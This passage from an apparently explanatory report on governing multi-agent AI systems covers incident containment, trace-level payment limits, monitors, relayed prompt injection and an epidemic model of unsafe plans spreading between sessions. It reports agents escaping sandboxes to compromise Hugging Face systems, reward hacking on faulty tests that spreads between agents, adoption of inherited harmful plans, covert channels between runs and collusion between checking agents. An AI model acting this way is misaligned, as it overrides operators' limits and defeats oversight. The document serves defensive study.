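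An attacker who steers the agent continuously is an exception. Kumar and colleagues include agents operated by an adversary under ASI10, and such an agent may need a fresh instruction for every step. If it does, cutting off the attacker both removes the cause and stops the agent. A responder can test this by blocking the attacker's channel and watching what the agent does. Someone still has to notice the attack first, and blocking the channel doesn't recover files the attacker has already received.

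### Harm can grow until someone intervenes

Operators need to know how much of the harm from a deviation comes late enough for someone to prevent it. In Snyk's example of Knight Capital, the losses averaged nearly $10 million a minute. If they came at an even rate, stopping the system after ten minutes would have saved about $340 million.

The Hugging Face attack was slower. Agents began exploiting a new flaw to reach the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. A response within two days of the first exploitation could have come before the most serious harm. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after that harm had ended, and took its first containment measures the next day. OpenAI could still stop the agents, but by then this was of little use to Hugging Face.

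Delay can also make the deviation itself worse if later plans build on an early mistake, as in the drift that *Security of OpenClaw Agents* describes.

Some deviations do all their damage in one action. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database or publishes patients' medical records, stopping it a second later achieves very little. The operator has to prevent such actions, for instance by withholding permission or requiring approval first. Some further harm may still be preventable afterwards. For example, the owner of a leaked password can replace it.

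It would help to know how often deviations are irreversible. Kumar and colleagues intended to record this, but public sources contained too little information for them to analyse.

### A first deviation becomes likely at scale

Suppose an operator runs M independent sessions, each with a small probability p of producing a deviation. The chance that every session stays within bounds is (1 − p)^M, so the chance of at least one deviation is 1 − (1 − p)^M.

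With p at 1 in 100,000 and M at 100,000, the chance is about 63%. An operator running 274 sessions a day reaches 100,000 sessions in a year. If better prevention lowers p to 1 in a million, the chance over the same number of sessions drops to about 10%. It returns to 63% if the operator runs a million sessions, because the result depends almost entirely on M multiplied by p.

Real sessions don't all carry the same risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general formula, which gives every query its own probability and multiplies the chances that each one passes safely. Suppose 99,990 sessions are perfectly safe and ten have a 10% chance of deviation. The average is still 1 in 100,000, and the chance of at least one deviation is about 65%, slightly higher than if every session carried the same risk. Uneven risk doesn't protect the operator,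 but it makes prevention more promising if someone can identify the ten dangerous sessions.

Tests before deployment are usually too small to find such cases. An operator would need about 300,000 independent sessions without a deviation to be 95% confident that the chance of one per session is no higher than 1 in 100,000. Jones and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by estimating how likely each test query was to produce bad behaviour, even if it had not yet done so, and extrapolating from the riskiest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for planning, but a tenfold error can mean the difference between a 10% and a 63% chance of at least one deviation over many sessions. They also tested much older models than today's, and a single query is simpler than a long agent session.

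The public record of incidents can't supply p either, so the value of 1 in 100,000 is only an illustration.

#### When failures are correlated

Sessions that share a model can share its flaws. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new model never deviates and a 10% chance that it deviates once in 10,000 sessions. The average rate is again 1 in 100,000, but the chance of seeing any deviation over 100,000 sessions is now only about 10%. If the flaw exists, the operator should expect about ten deviations. For the same average rate, this correlation makes it less likely that any deviation occurs but increases the number to expect when one does. Replacing the model in every session at once also takes this risk again, whatever the old model's record was.

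Agents that influence one another create a different kind of correlation. If their sessions are independent until the first deviation, the chance of at least one deviation is still 63%, but the first can lead to others. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and passed on what they had learned, so the formula for independent sessions would have poorly predicted how many of them deviated.

Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose monitoring misses one deviation in 100, independently of what caused it. The chance of at least one unnoticed deviation in 100,000 sessions is then about 1%. If every agent that escapes its limits can also switch off the monitoring, the chance returns to 63%. OpenAI similarly concluded after the incident that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

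An operator can reduce p to zero for some actions by making them impossible. For example, an agent on a computer with no network connection cannot email anyone. But useful agents need some outside connection, and OpenAI's incident began at one of the few the company had left open, a package store it had set up partly so that agents would not need to contact public sites directly.

### Prevention may be the better purchase

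The expected loss from deviations is roughly the number of deviations multiplied by the average loss from each. Halving either halves the total, so an operator should spend money wherever that lowers it most. Sometimes that will be prevention, because narrowing a credential may take only an hour, while paying people to watch agents day and night is expensive.

Suppose the invoice company runs 10,000 sessions a year, with p again at 1 in 100,000, so the chance of a deviation in any year is about 10%. If a deviation leads to a single wrong payment of €5,000, the expected loss is about €500 a year, and a monitoring team would make no sense. But a payment agent that carries on could make forty transfers of €4,900 to registered accounts, none of which needs human approval, at a total cost of €196,000. The company still doesn't need a monitoring team, but someone should check the bank statement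 every day and know how to switch the agent off.

Operators therefore need behavioural governance even when prevention is good. Good prevention reduces how often they need it, and the size of the possible loss determines how much of it is justified. Public incidents are little help in setting the exact balance between the two, because the sources for 390 of Kumar and colleagues' 487 records do not report how the safeguards performed.

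Published advice tends to emphasize prevention and detection more than recovery. Sotiropoulos sorts his main recommendations under "Prevent" and "Detect", and includes measures that limit the damage, such as throttling agents or separating them from one another, under "Detect". But SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* mentions OWASP's advice on "kill switches", which cut off a compromised agent or tool.

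### When the cause matters again

Separating the cause from the aftermath helps most in the first hours, when responders know that an agent is outside its scope but don't know why. They can contain the agent without knowing the cause. The separation helps less when they want to restart the agent, because they can't do that safely until they know the cause. If the poisoned web page is still online, a clean copy of the coding agent may read it and start leaking files again. If the behaviour came from the model's training, a clean copy will have the same tendency.

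Separating prevention from recovery is also a poor way to organise a budget or a security team. A credential that opens only one folder serves both purposes, because it makes some deviations impossible and limits the damage from others. If a company gave prevention to one department and recovery to another, it could easily find that neither had thought to restrict the credential.

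## How actions that each look legitimate add up to harm

A narrow credential limits what one agent can do, but a series of actions can cause harm even when the agents' credentials permit each one. Small purchases can together exceed a daily budget, and two facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. The operator's checks may all work as designed, and the logs may contain no blocked actions.

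### Rules about actions and rules about traces

An operator can apply a rule about actions, such as "no payment above €10,000", by looking at one action at a time. A rule about traces (sequences of actions), such as "no supplier may receive more than €50,000 a day", also depends on what has already happened. In symbols, an action rule is a test p(a), and a trace a₁, a₂, …, aₙ complies if every action in it passes. A trace rule is a test P(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) of the whole sequence, and it often can't be split into separate tests of each action.

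A checker that doesn't remember earlier payments cannot enforce the supplier limit. Suppose it receives two identical requests to pay €9,000, one for the supplier's first payment of the day and one for its sixth. The limit allows the first payment but not the sixth, which would bring the total to €54,000. The checker has the same information both times, so however intelligent it is, it gives the same answer to both requests and gets one wrong.

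*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) establishes the limits of a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one. The monitor can use a record of past steps, but it has no information about future steps or what the program might have done instead. It can therefore enforce a policy only if whether an execution complies depends on that execution alone, no later step can undo a violation, and every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property.

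The supplier limit qualifies if it applies throughout the day. If the limit applied only to the midnight balance after refunds, the monitor would still have to stop payments at €50,000, because the refunds might never arrive.

Schneider's simplest example is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program reads one, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send anything. This takes one bit of memory, whereas the supplier limit needs a running total for each supplier. The monitor also has to receive every relevant step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the policy fails if the monitor's definition of sending leaves one out.

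Some policies cannot be enforced by any such monitor. It cannot guarantee that a supplier will eventually be paid, because at any moment the payment might still come. It also cannot exactly enforce a ban on leaking information, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret were different. Banning all messages after an agent reads a file prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

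*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. It defines a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would break the rules. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path. In a multi-agent system, the organisation's state matters as much as the path, because the relevant history may belong to other agents.

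### Five agents and one supplier

Suppose a company caps single payments at €10,000 and total payments to each supplier at €50,000 a day. Five payment agents each pay the same supplier two invoices of €9,000, for a total of €90,000.

| What the company checks | Amount | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment | €9,000 | €10,000 | Pass |
| Each agent's total for the supplier | €18,000 | €50,000 | Pass |
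| The supplier's total across all agents | €90,000 | €50,000 | Breach |

Giving each agent its own monitor with a memory doesn't solve the problem. Schneider shows that monitors used together enforce only the combination of their separate policies, so five monitors that each limit one agent to €50,000 would let the supplier receive €250,000. A check on the combined total would have allowed five payments and stopped the sixth.

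It is hard to call any of these five agents rogue, because each stayed within its own permissions. The agent that made the sixth payment did so only because of how the payments happened to be scheduled. If the company suspends that agent, the other four can together exceed the limit again tomorrow.

The company could instead divide the limit in advance and allow each agent to pay the supplier €10,000 a day. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes this kind of arrangement for delegated work, in which the workers' combined limits stay within the limit for the whole job. Dividing the limit is safe but inflexible. If one agent receives five €9,000 invoices from the supplier, it can pay only one that day, even though the €45,000 total is within the company's limit.

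Showing every agent the supplier's running total can also fail, because two agents may read it at the same moment. If the total is €36,000, each may decide that paying another €9,000 is acceptable, and together they bring it to €54,000. To prevent this, one piece of software has to check the total and record the payment in a single step.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested a similar case with a planner, an executor and a verifier that shared a budget of 20 command runs. The team overspent in all five trials. When the agents were shown the live count, they still overspent in four out of five. When the surrounding software refused the 21st run, they never overspent, and their average progress on the task did not fall. Refusing the run almost guarantees that the team stays within budget, so the four failures with the count visible are more informative. Five trials are too few to estimate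 a rate, but they show that agents can exceed a shared limit they know about.

*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) examines a system whose components plan parts of a job under shared limits. Running the components one after another produced plans that broke a shared limit for 51% of requests. The figure fell to 5.2% of requests with a budget when weighted by the budgets users chose, most of which were well above the minimum. Dividing the cap among the components in advance did not fix the problem. Fixed shares sometimes looked more robust, but only because they left part of the cap unspent.

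### Harm split over time

A single agent can also break a trace rule if its actions are far enough apart. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes an insurer that requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the software routes the case for automatic processing. A later document adds a valid claim for $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but the check has already run, so the insurer issues a quote without a manager's review.

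One step applied the rule before the figure was final, and the later step that produced the final figure did not have the rule. The insurer could run the check last, but that becomes awkward when it must enforce several limits on figures that become final at different stages.

In another of their examples, a purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day, exceeding the daily limit by $20, because nobody had built a check on the daily total. The insurer can repeat an existing check on the final figure, but the purchasing company has to create a new one and store the daily total somewhere that persists between sessions. Otherwise, an agent that starts a new session for each purchase will appear to have its full daily budget every time.

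Financial regulators have long dealt with the same problem. Rules against structuring apply to a series of related transactions, such as cash deposits that someone keeps just below a reporting threshold. Kurady and colleagues' cases illustrate such violations but do not measure how often they occur in practice.

### Facts split between agents

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, study what they call context-fragmented violations, in which each action complies with the rules that the acting agent knows, but the sequence breaks a rule of the organisation as a whole. In their main example, a research department is working on a secret project called Titan. Its agent, which knows that the name is secret, writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. A marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, reads the log and sends out an email about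 the improvement without knowing that the name is secret.

Wu and Gong prove that no check limited to the marketing agent's own information can reliably prevent this. As with the checker without memory, such a check can't distinguish this log entry from an identical one about an ordinary project, so it would have to allow both emails or block both.

Wu and Gong also built 200 workflows, 160 with a violation and 40 without, involving 17 agents in seven departments. Each agent's instructions included only the rules that someone in its role would realistically know, so the senior engineer's instructions omitted the personnel department's rules on salary data. Eight models went ahead with the violation at rates ranging from 14% of the risky cases (Claude Opus 4.6) to 98% (GPT-5.4-mini). Wu and Gong then added a check across departments. It labelled each piece of data with its origin and restrictions,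 and before an agent acted, it queried the department of origin about whether the action was allowed. The violation rates fell to between 3% and 6%.

All eight models lacked the same facts, so the wide range in their results suggests that missing facts were only part of the cause. The rest is probably how readily each model carries out a doubtful request. Wu and Gong note that the more cautious models complete fewer tasks. The improvement from the added check is less surprising than it looks, because the check could consult restrictions that the models had never received. The check also works only for rules written in a form that software can look up.

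Facts can also disappear before they reach the person who decides. In another case from Kurady and colleagues, an insurance application contains five facts that matter, including a large earlier loss "under investigation". One agent merges the file with outside data, another condenses it into a risk profile and a third prepares a packet for the underwriter. Each summary is faithful to the version before it, but the packet contains only one of the five facts. The underwriter reads the packet carefully and approves the application, although the full application called for a referral. Human approval can therefore fail to protect an operator even when no one skips the review.

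### Authority that grows through delegation

A request can gain authority as agents pass it on. Yang and colleagues trace an attack in which text from outside enters a system and trusted agents relay it to an agent that can run code or send email, neither of which the outsider has the right to do. Each agent receives a reasonable-looking task from another agent it is supposed to trust, and the last one acts within its own permissions. Information about where the request came from and what it was for is lost as it is relayed.

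A permission check at the last step passes because the emailing agent is allowed to send email. To prevent the attack, the operator needs a rule that covers the whole chain, such as requiring human approval before a request from outside the company can lead to an email. The software can enforce that rule only if the record of where the request came from is kept through every handoff, even when an agent rewrites the request in its own words.

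Agents can also gain authority by changing the figures that determine who decides. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that must refer any application with three or more material exceptions to a senior person. The software initially finds four. One component corrects an address, which removes an exception, another treats a loss as a duplicate, and a third judges a discrepancy in floor area too small to matter. The routing software then counts only one exception and keeps the application on the automatic route. Together, the components have determined who handles the application, although none of them had permission to decide that.

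The example is weaker than it first appears. If the address was wrong and the loss was a duplicate, the application had only two exceptions and never needed a referral. Kurady and colleagues say that correcting a plain error does not count as a violation. Whether the insurer has lost control depends on how many of the changes were matters of judgement, so counting the changes is not enough to tell.

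### Agreement without independent evidence

Suppose three agents check whether a supplier's bank details are genuine, and each misses a forgery 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same forgery once in a thousand cases. But if all three rely on the same entry in the supplier register and a thief has altered it, they will all approve the forgery. Yang and colleagues list shared models, prompts, search tools and poisoned sources among the reasons agents lose this independence. They also cite work in which individually truthful reports led a group of agents to a false conclusion.

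A vote can add little when every voter lacks the same fact. In another of Heng's experiments, three teams kept changing a shared setting, and the model had to name the version in effect. Heng hid the last change, so the model could not tell which of three possible histories had occurred. With longer reasoning, majority votes or separate reviewer roles, it got between 12 and 17 of 40 answers right, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. After Heng added one sentence stating the missing fact, the model got all 40 right.

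Shared information can also make agents act together without agreeing to. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a hypothetical company with fifty purchasing agents, each of which buys for one product line and can place orders of up to $50,000. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a day, which is normally plenty because the agents buy at different times. Then a supplier's price alert gives many of them the same good reason to buy at once. If the company checks only individual orders, the agents exceed its daily limit by a factor of 2.4. A manager might mistake the orders for many separate judgements that prices are about to rise, when they are all responses to a single alert.

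### Does the interaction cause the harm?

A failure in a multi-agent system isn't necessarily caused by the interaction between agents. In their survey, Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play, and propose removing the interaction to test whether the failure remains. The examples in this table come from the invoice system and the five payment agents.

| Role of interaction | Example | Result of removing the interaction |
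|---|---|---|
| Inherited: interaction changes little | An agent misreads €4,200 as €42,000 | The failure remains |
| Amplified: interaction makes a failure likelier, wider, more lasting or more powerful | One agent obeys a hidden order in an invoice and misleads four others | The failure remains but does less harm |
| Composition-induced: the failure appears only when agents or steps combine | Five agents pay one supplier €90,000 | The failure disappears |
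| Structurally multi-agent: the rule concerns the relation between agents | Two agents that should check each other secretly agree to approve everything | The test no longer makes sense |

If the company in the €90,000 breach had given all ten invoices to one agent and kept the same check on that agent's total, the agent would have stopped after five payments, at €45,000. The breach therefore depends on how the work was divided. A single agent has nobody to collude with, so researchers studying collusion have to keep both agents and change the relation between them instead, for instance by cutting off their private channel.

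Few studies make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, the failure could also have occurred with a single agent, but only six of those included a single-agent version. In 36, at least part of the evaluation had no meaningful single-agent counterpart, and only 12 of those varied the relation between agents. Most of this research therefore shows that multi-agent systems can fail, but not that having several agents causes the failure.

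Wu and Gong's experiment partly meets this standard. They compared data moving within a department with data moving between departments, and the best models' violations nearly disappeared when the data stayed within a department. A cleaner test would give the same model every department's rules and repeat the same tasks. If GPT-5.4-mini still went ahead in most cases, the division of knowledge would not be its main problem. Conjunctive prompt attacks hide a harmful request by splitting it into several pieces. Yang and colleagues single out a study of these attacks as a direct test of composition because it tested single pieces as well as the combination.

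### Harmless work often forms the same pattern

Critics can fairly object that nearly all useful work consists of small permitted steps that add up to something larger. Ten invoices for €9,000 each may be for ten separate deliveries of cardboard, and employees routinely read files and then send messages. If an operator treated every such sequence as suspicious, its agents would get little done.

The best reply is that the rule should name the total or outcome it forbids. "Many payments just below the approval threshold" describes a pattern, which has to be detected statistically, and that produces false alarms. If the rule instead forbids paying one supplier more than €50,000 a day, the ten payments break it even if every invoice is genuine. If the company needs that much cardboard, a manager can raise the limit for the day, and the exception will be on record.

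This works less well for secrets, where the forbidden outcome is another person or agent working out the secret. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) divided customer records among agents so that no single agent held anything sensitive. One agent might hold the name for each customer number, another the purchases, and a third the insurance claims. By questioning all three, an attacker could learn that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition was buying equipment to monitor his heart.

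The 119 test scenarios included both harmless and sensitive combinations of facts. The attacking agent received a correct plan, so the results are close to a worst case. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, two of the three defending models blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive queries. When the defenders also tried to infer the questioner's goal, the three models blocked 89% to 97%, but success on the harmless tasks fell from roughly 65–76% to 53–62%. A third method, which let the defenders pool their records of earlier questions and gave each of them a veto, blocked 86% to 90% and kept harmless success at 66% to 70%. Sharing the history gave a better balance than making each agent more suspicious, although it still prevented some useful work.

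Wu and Gong's check has a similar drawback. A model that judged each action separately caught 74% of the violations and blocked none of the legitimate workflows. Wu and Gong's check, which looks across departments, caught 96%, but its published scores imply that it also blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate workflows. Those workflows were deliberately similar to violations, so the check should block a smaller share of ordinary work. Still, it tends to block too much because restrictions follow the data through every rewording. In one of Wu and Gong's examples, successive summaries turn a bug fix in Project Titan into "Improved login security". That phrase reveals nothing about Titan, but it would keep Titan's restrictions.

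Some outcomes are also hard to define exactly. Whether an insurance exception is material depends on a standard written in prose, which somebody has to interpret. Kurady and colleagues warn that a language model interpreting it may share the assumptions of the agents it is checking and approve the same mistake. Even a limit in euros depends on knowing who is being paid. A supplier with two entries in the register could receive €100,000 a day while the software found each entry's total to be within the limit.

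## How one agent's deviation spreads to others

The five agents that together paid one supplier €90,000 did not influence one another. In other cases, one agent leaves its scope and other agents adopt its behaviour. The payment agent that found a password in a shared folder, corrected the supplier register and paid could cause this by leaving a note for later sessions. In the note, it might explain that blocked transfers go through after a correction to the register, and where to find the password. A later session that might never have looked for a password would then only have to follow what looks like office procedure.

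### Originating a plan and adopting one

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish originating an unsafe plan from adopting another agent's. An agent that originates a plan has to think of it, work out that it is possible and go past the limit that forbids it. An agent that adopts a plan receives it with most of this work done, sometimes with signs that it has already succeeded. An agent can therefore be very unlikely to originate a plan and still quite likely to adopt it. Tests that give each agent a fresh task and count violations measure only how often agents originate such plans.

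Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that models that keep to their goal on their own can still continue another agent's drift when they take over its run. In a simulated stock-trading task, agents had orders to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to favour low emissions instead. Over 30 steps, only the small GPT-4o-mini drifted from these orders. When the other models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is today.

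### An epidemic model of agent sessions

Wu and colleagues adapt an epidemiological model of infectious disease to describe a whole system rather than a single handoff. It assigns a state to each session, so two sessions of the same AI model can be in different states at the same time.

| State | Condition of the session | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | Its context contains nothing from a deviating session | A payment session starts with an ordinary list of invoices |
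| Exposed | It has received the unsafe plan but has not acted on it or passed it on | It reads the note about the password |
| Infected | It follows the plan and can pass it on | It changes the register and adds a tip to the note |
| Recovered | It has returned to authorised work, or someone has isolated or reset it | It stops using the password and reports the blocked transfer |

An exposed session may reject the plan and never become infected. Resetting an infected session removes the deviation from its context, but the session is then susceptible again because the model's weights never changed.

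The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of sessions that one infected session goes on to infect while nearly all the others are still clean. If all sessions are alike, then

R0 = d × q

where d is the number of handoffs a deviating session makes before it corrects itself or someone stops it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the plan.

Suppose a deviating session hands on work twice an hour and someone takes two hours to stop it, so d is 4. If q is 0.4, R0 is 1.6, and each generation of infected sessions is on average 1.6 times as large as the one before. The tenth generation after the first session would contain about 110 sessions. However, if recipients respond independently, all four reject the plan in 13% of cases (0.6⁴), and the chain eventually dies out by itself in about 23%.

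If someone stops each deviating session after one hour instead of two, d falls to 2 and R0 to 0.8. The first session then infects 0.8 others on average, those infect 0.64, and so on. The expected total, including the first session, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 sessions, whereas with the slower response the outbreak could fill the system.

Calculating R0 from an average q can be misleading if sessions differ. Suppose half the sessions run a model with a q of 0.7 and half run one with a q of 0.1, for an average of 0.4. If d is 2 and handoffs are spread evenly across both models, R0 is still 0.8. But if sessions hand work only to others that run the same model, R0 is 1.4 in the more susceptible half, and a large cascade can develop there. For mixed systems, Wu and colleagues replace the product of q and d with a table of how many sessions of each type a session of any given type infects,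 and calculate R0 from that.

The formula describes the start of an outbreak in a very large system. In a real system, clean sessions run out, the same sessions may contact each other repeatedly, and several can fail from a shared cause without infecting one another. Wu and colleagues therefore treat R0 as a value operators must estimate for each system.

### Why fewer first deviations do not lower R0

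The formula does not include the chance of a first deviation, which grows with the number of sessions an operator runs. That chance determines how often an outbreak can begin, while d and q determine how far each one spreads.

If a system has ten first deviations a year and an R0 of 0.8, the operator should expect 50 affected sessions a year. Halving the number of first deviations halves the total to 25, but the average cascade is still five sessions. Halving d instead lowers R0 to 0.4 and the average cascade to 1.7 sessions, for a total of about 17. In this example, limiting the spread reduces the total more than an equal improvement in prevention.

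The difference is greater above the threshold. With d at 4 and q at 0.4, each first deviation has about a 77% chance of starting a large cascade. Five first deviations give a 99.9% chance of at least one large cascade, so reducing their number from ten to five barely lowers the risk. Prevention would have to make first deviations so rare that the operator could expect years without one.

Some preventive measures also lower R0. A model that has learned to respect limits may produce fewer unsafe plans and reject more of those it encounters. If the company removes the password from the shared folder, the note becomes useless to every session that reads it.

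### What RogueHandoff-20 measured

Wu and colleagues tested one part of the model, a recipient's willingness to continue an unsafe plan. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 simulated office and technical tasks, such as paying invoices, releasing software and handling medical email. The agent has four tools in each task. Two inspect the situation, one takes a forbidden action, and one completes the task safely.

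Wu and colleagues tested every model on each task under three conditions. In the normal condition, the model received a legitimate task. In the direct condition, it received a malicious request. In the handoff condition, it inherited a history in which another agent had received the same malicious request, inspected the situation and prepared the forbidden action but not yet carried it out. The recipient's only new instruction was "Continue". The researchers produced these histories with a Qwen model modified to weaken its safeguards, because waiting for natural failures would have been slow. A protected log recorded which actions the recipient itself carried out, so threatening words and failed attempts did not count as harm.

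| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct malicious request | Harm after an inherited history | Increase over direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

The direct requests had the same malicious goal, target and tools, so a model that refused the request but continued the history was responding to how it received the goal. For DeepSeek, nine of the 20 tasks changed from harmless to harmful and none changed the other way. Qwen's 5-point increase means very little, because two tasks became harmful, one became harmless, and the model already obeyed nearly every direct request.

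Each task was run only once per condition. Finding no harm in 20 tasks is compatible with a true harm rate as high as 13.9%, so the normal condition cannot show that spontaneous deviations are rare. The histories were also synthetic and came from one model, and nobody knows how closely they resemble what a naturally deviating agent would pass on.

Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R0 from their handoff results, because they measured a single handoff and never observed a chain of transmission. Using those results to set q at 0.4 would put R0 above 1 once a deviating session made three handoffs. But the true q could be higher, because the benchmark would miss an agent that adopts a plan and passes it on without carrying it out. It could also be lower, because an ordinary message may be much less persuasive than a complete history.

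### Histories that end in a complete action

Wu and colleagues also truncated the histories to roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of their text and gave them to two of the models. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 5%, 20% and 5% of cases, compared with 40% after the full history. DeepSeek did no harm after any of the partial histories, but did harm in 85% of cases after the full one. Harm did not rise steadily as the histories got longer, which suggests that the amount of unsafe text does not explain it.

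The full history ended with a complete but unexecuted tool request, which named the forbidden action and its exact target. The recipient only had to repeat the request to carry out the action. The partial results for GLM suggest a similar pattern. All six harmful cases were among the 22 in which the history was cut just after a complete tool request, and none were among the 38 in which it was cut in the middle of text.

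This evidence is only suggestive, because Wu and colleagues did not vary the type of ending separately from the length. DeepSeek's zeros also do not show that it recognised the plan as unsafe. In the 60 partial cases it did no harm, but it never completed the task safely either. It ran out of time or left the matter unresolved.

### Paths between supposedly separate runs

Adoption matters only if a plan can reach another session. Wu and colleagues looked for routes between sessions in 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing agents, where many runs often take place side by side and are supposed to be independent. They tested some of the possible routes on their own machines.

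The set-up mini-SWE-agent puts each run in its own Docker container, an isolated software environment, but the containers share a network by default. Wu and colleagues used only the tools an agent would have to start a small service in one container and read from it in another. The second container received three freshly generated markers intact. Disconnecting it from the network blocked the transfer. The same kind of attempt failed in another system, Harbor, which gives each run its own network.

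Runs can also affect each other through shared files and applications. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, separate attempts at the same task shared a workspace, so one attempt could overwrite another's files. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, uses shared applications and accounts, so a post or saved record could in principle carry instructions from one run to the next.

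Wu and colleagues ran these tests without an AI model and supplied the address of the other container, so they showed that the paths existed, but not that agents would find or use them. OpenAI's agents did find such a path when they turned a package store into a message board. An operator who counts only the planned handoffs will underestimate d, because overlooked connections also raise it.

### Spread between ordinary agents

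Unlike Wu and colleagues' study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence of behaviour passing between agents that nobody had modified. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy that test. 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in this way when working alone.

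Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents running the same model under the same rule against cheating, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat and never copied the cheat, so q can vary greatly between models.

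Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. The share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest.

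Some agents probably discovered how to cheat on their own. The planted agent's six neighbours made up only about 3% of the ordinary agents, so they cannot account for the initial 11%. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail the test without cheating. An investigator who finds many agents doing the same forbidden thing therefore can't assume that they learned it from one another.

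The cheating also carried over to new work, but mainly within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39% cheated. Handing on short notes may therefore be safer than handing on a full history, at least if the notes leave out the shortcut.

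Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a far weaker effect. They formed 420 teams of three agents, gave each agent its own coding task with a contradictory test, and added a scripted teammate. When the teammate said in the chat that it had cheated, 66.2% of the agents cheated too, compared with 62.9% when it stayed silent. When it said it had left the test failing and reported the problem, 55.7% cheated.

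Several differences could explain why the teammate mattered less here. The agents had different tasks, so they could not copy a working solution. Most of them cheated even without encouragement, and some models had little room to change. The instructions also told every agent that its task was accepted once all the tests passed. In Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading a similar sentence, although their record was empty. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence. The two studies suggest that cheating spreads more easily through usable, apparently approved work than through a colleague's admission.

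Much longer chains are possible when someone designs the content to spread. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack carried by ordinary shared documents reached 60–80% of the assistants, with chains of up to eight handoffs. Because the attack was optimised to spread, the result is a poor guide to how far an accidental deviation would travel.

### Why agents adopt unsafe plans

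Wu and colleagues propose four explanations, which may well operate together. An agent may treat the previous agent's plan as if the operator had approved it. It may also complete the next step in a coherent sequence without reconsidering the decision that started it. Accurate observations in the history may make the forbidden action seem justified. For example, if the note about the password correctly describes the blocked invoice, a later session may also trust its advice about the register. Finally, a complete tool request may influence the agent more than the same proposal in prose.

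The jump at the end of the full history fits the last two explanations best, because the recipient had received both the accurate observations and a finished request, but it doesn't rule out the others. Wu and colleagues suggest an experiment that would include or remove the observations, the plan and the pending action in all eight combinations. A further comparison could use a harmless pending action. If agents carried it out just as readily, that would suggest that they complete any pending action, whether or not it is harmful.

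Vaid's results more directly support the idea of apparent approval. He showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. They copied it much more often when the record marked it as accepted, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when he added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Some agents also cited apparent approval in their written reasoning, for example "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Written reasoning can omit the real cause of a model's behaviour, so the effect of changing the label is stronger evidence.

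But the copying rate was high, at 68%, even when an audit had rejected the cheat. Vaid's other explanation is that the record shows the agent how to cheat. Honest code always failed the faulty test, and the teammate's code showed a way to pass it. This would explain why a correction attached to the unsafe work can fail, since the agent still has instructions for repeating that work.

### Team structure and mutual checking

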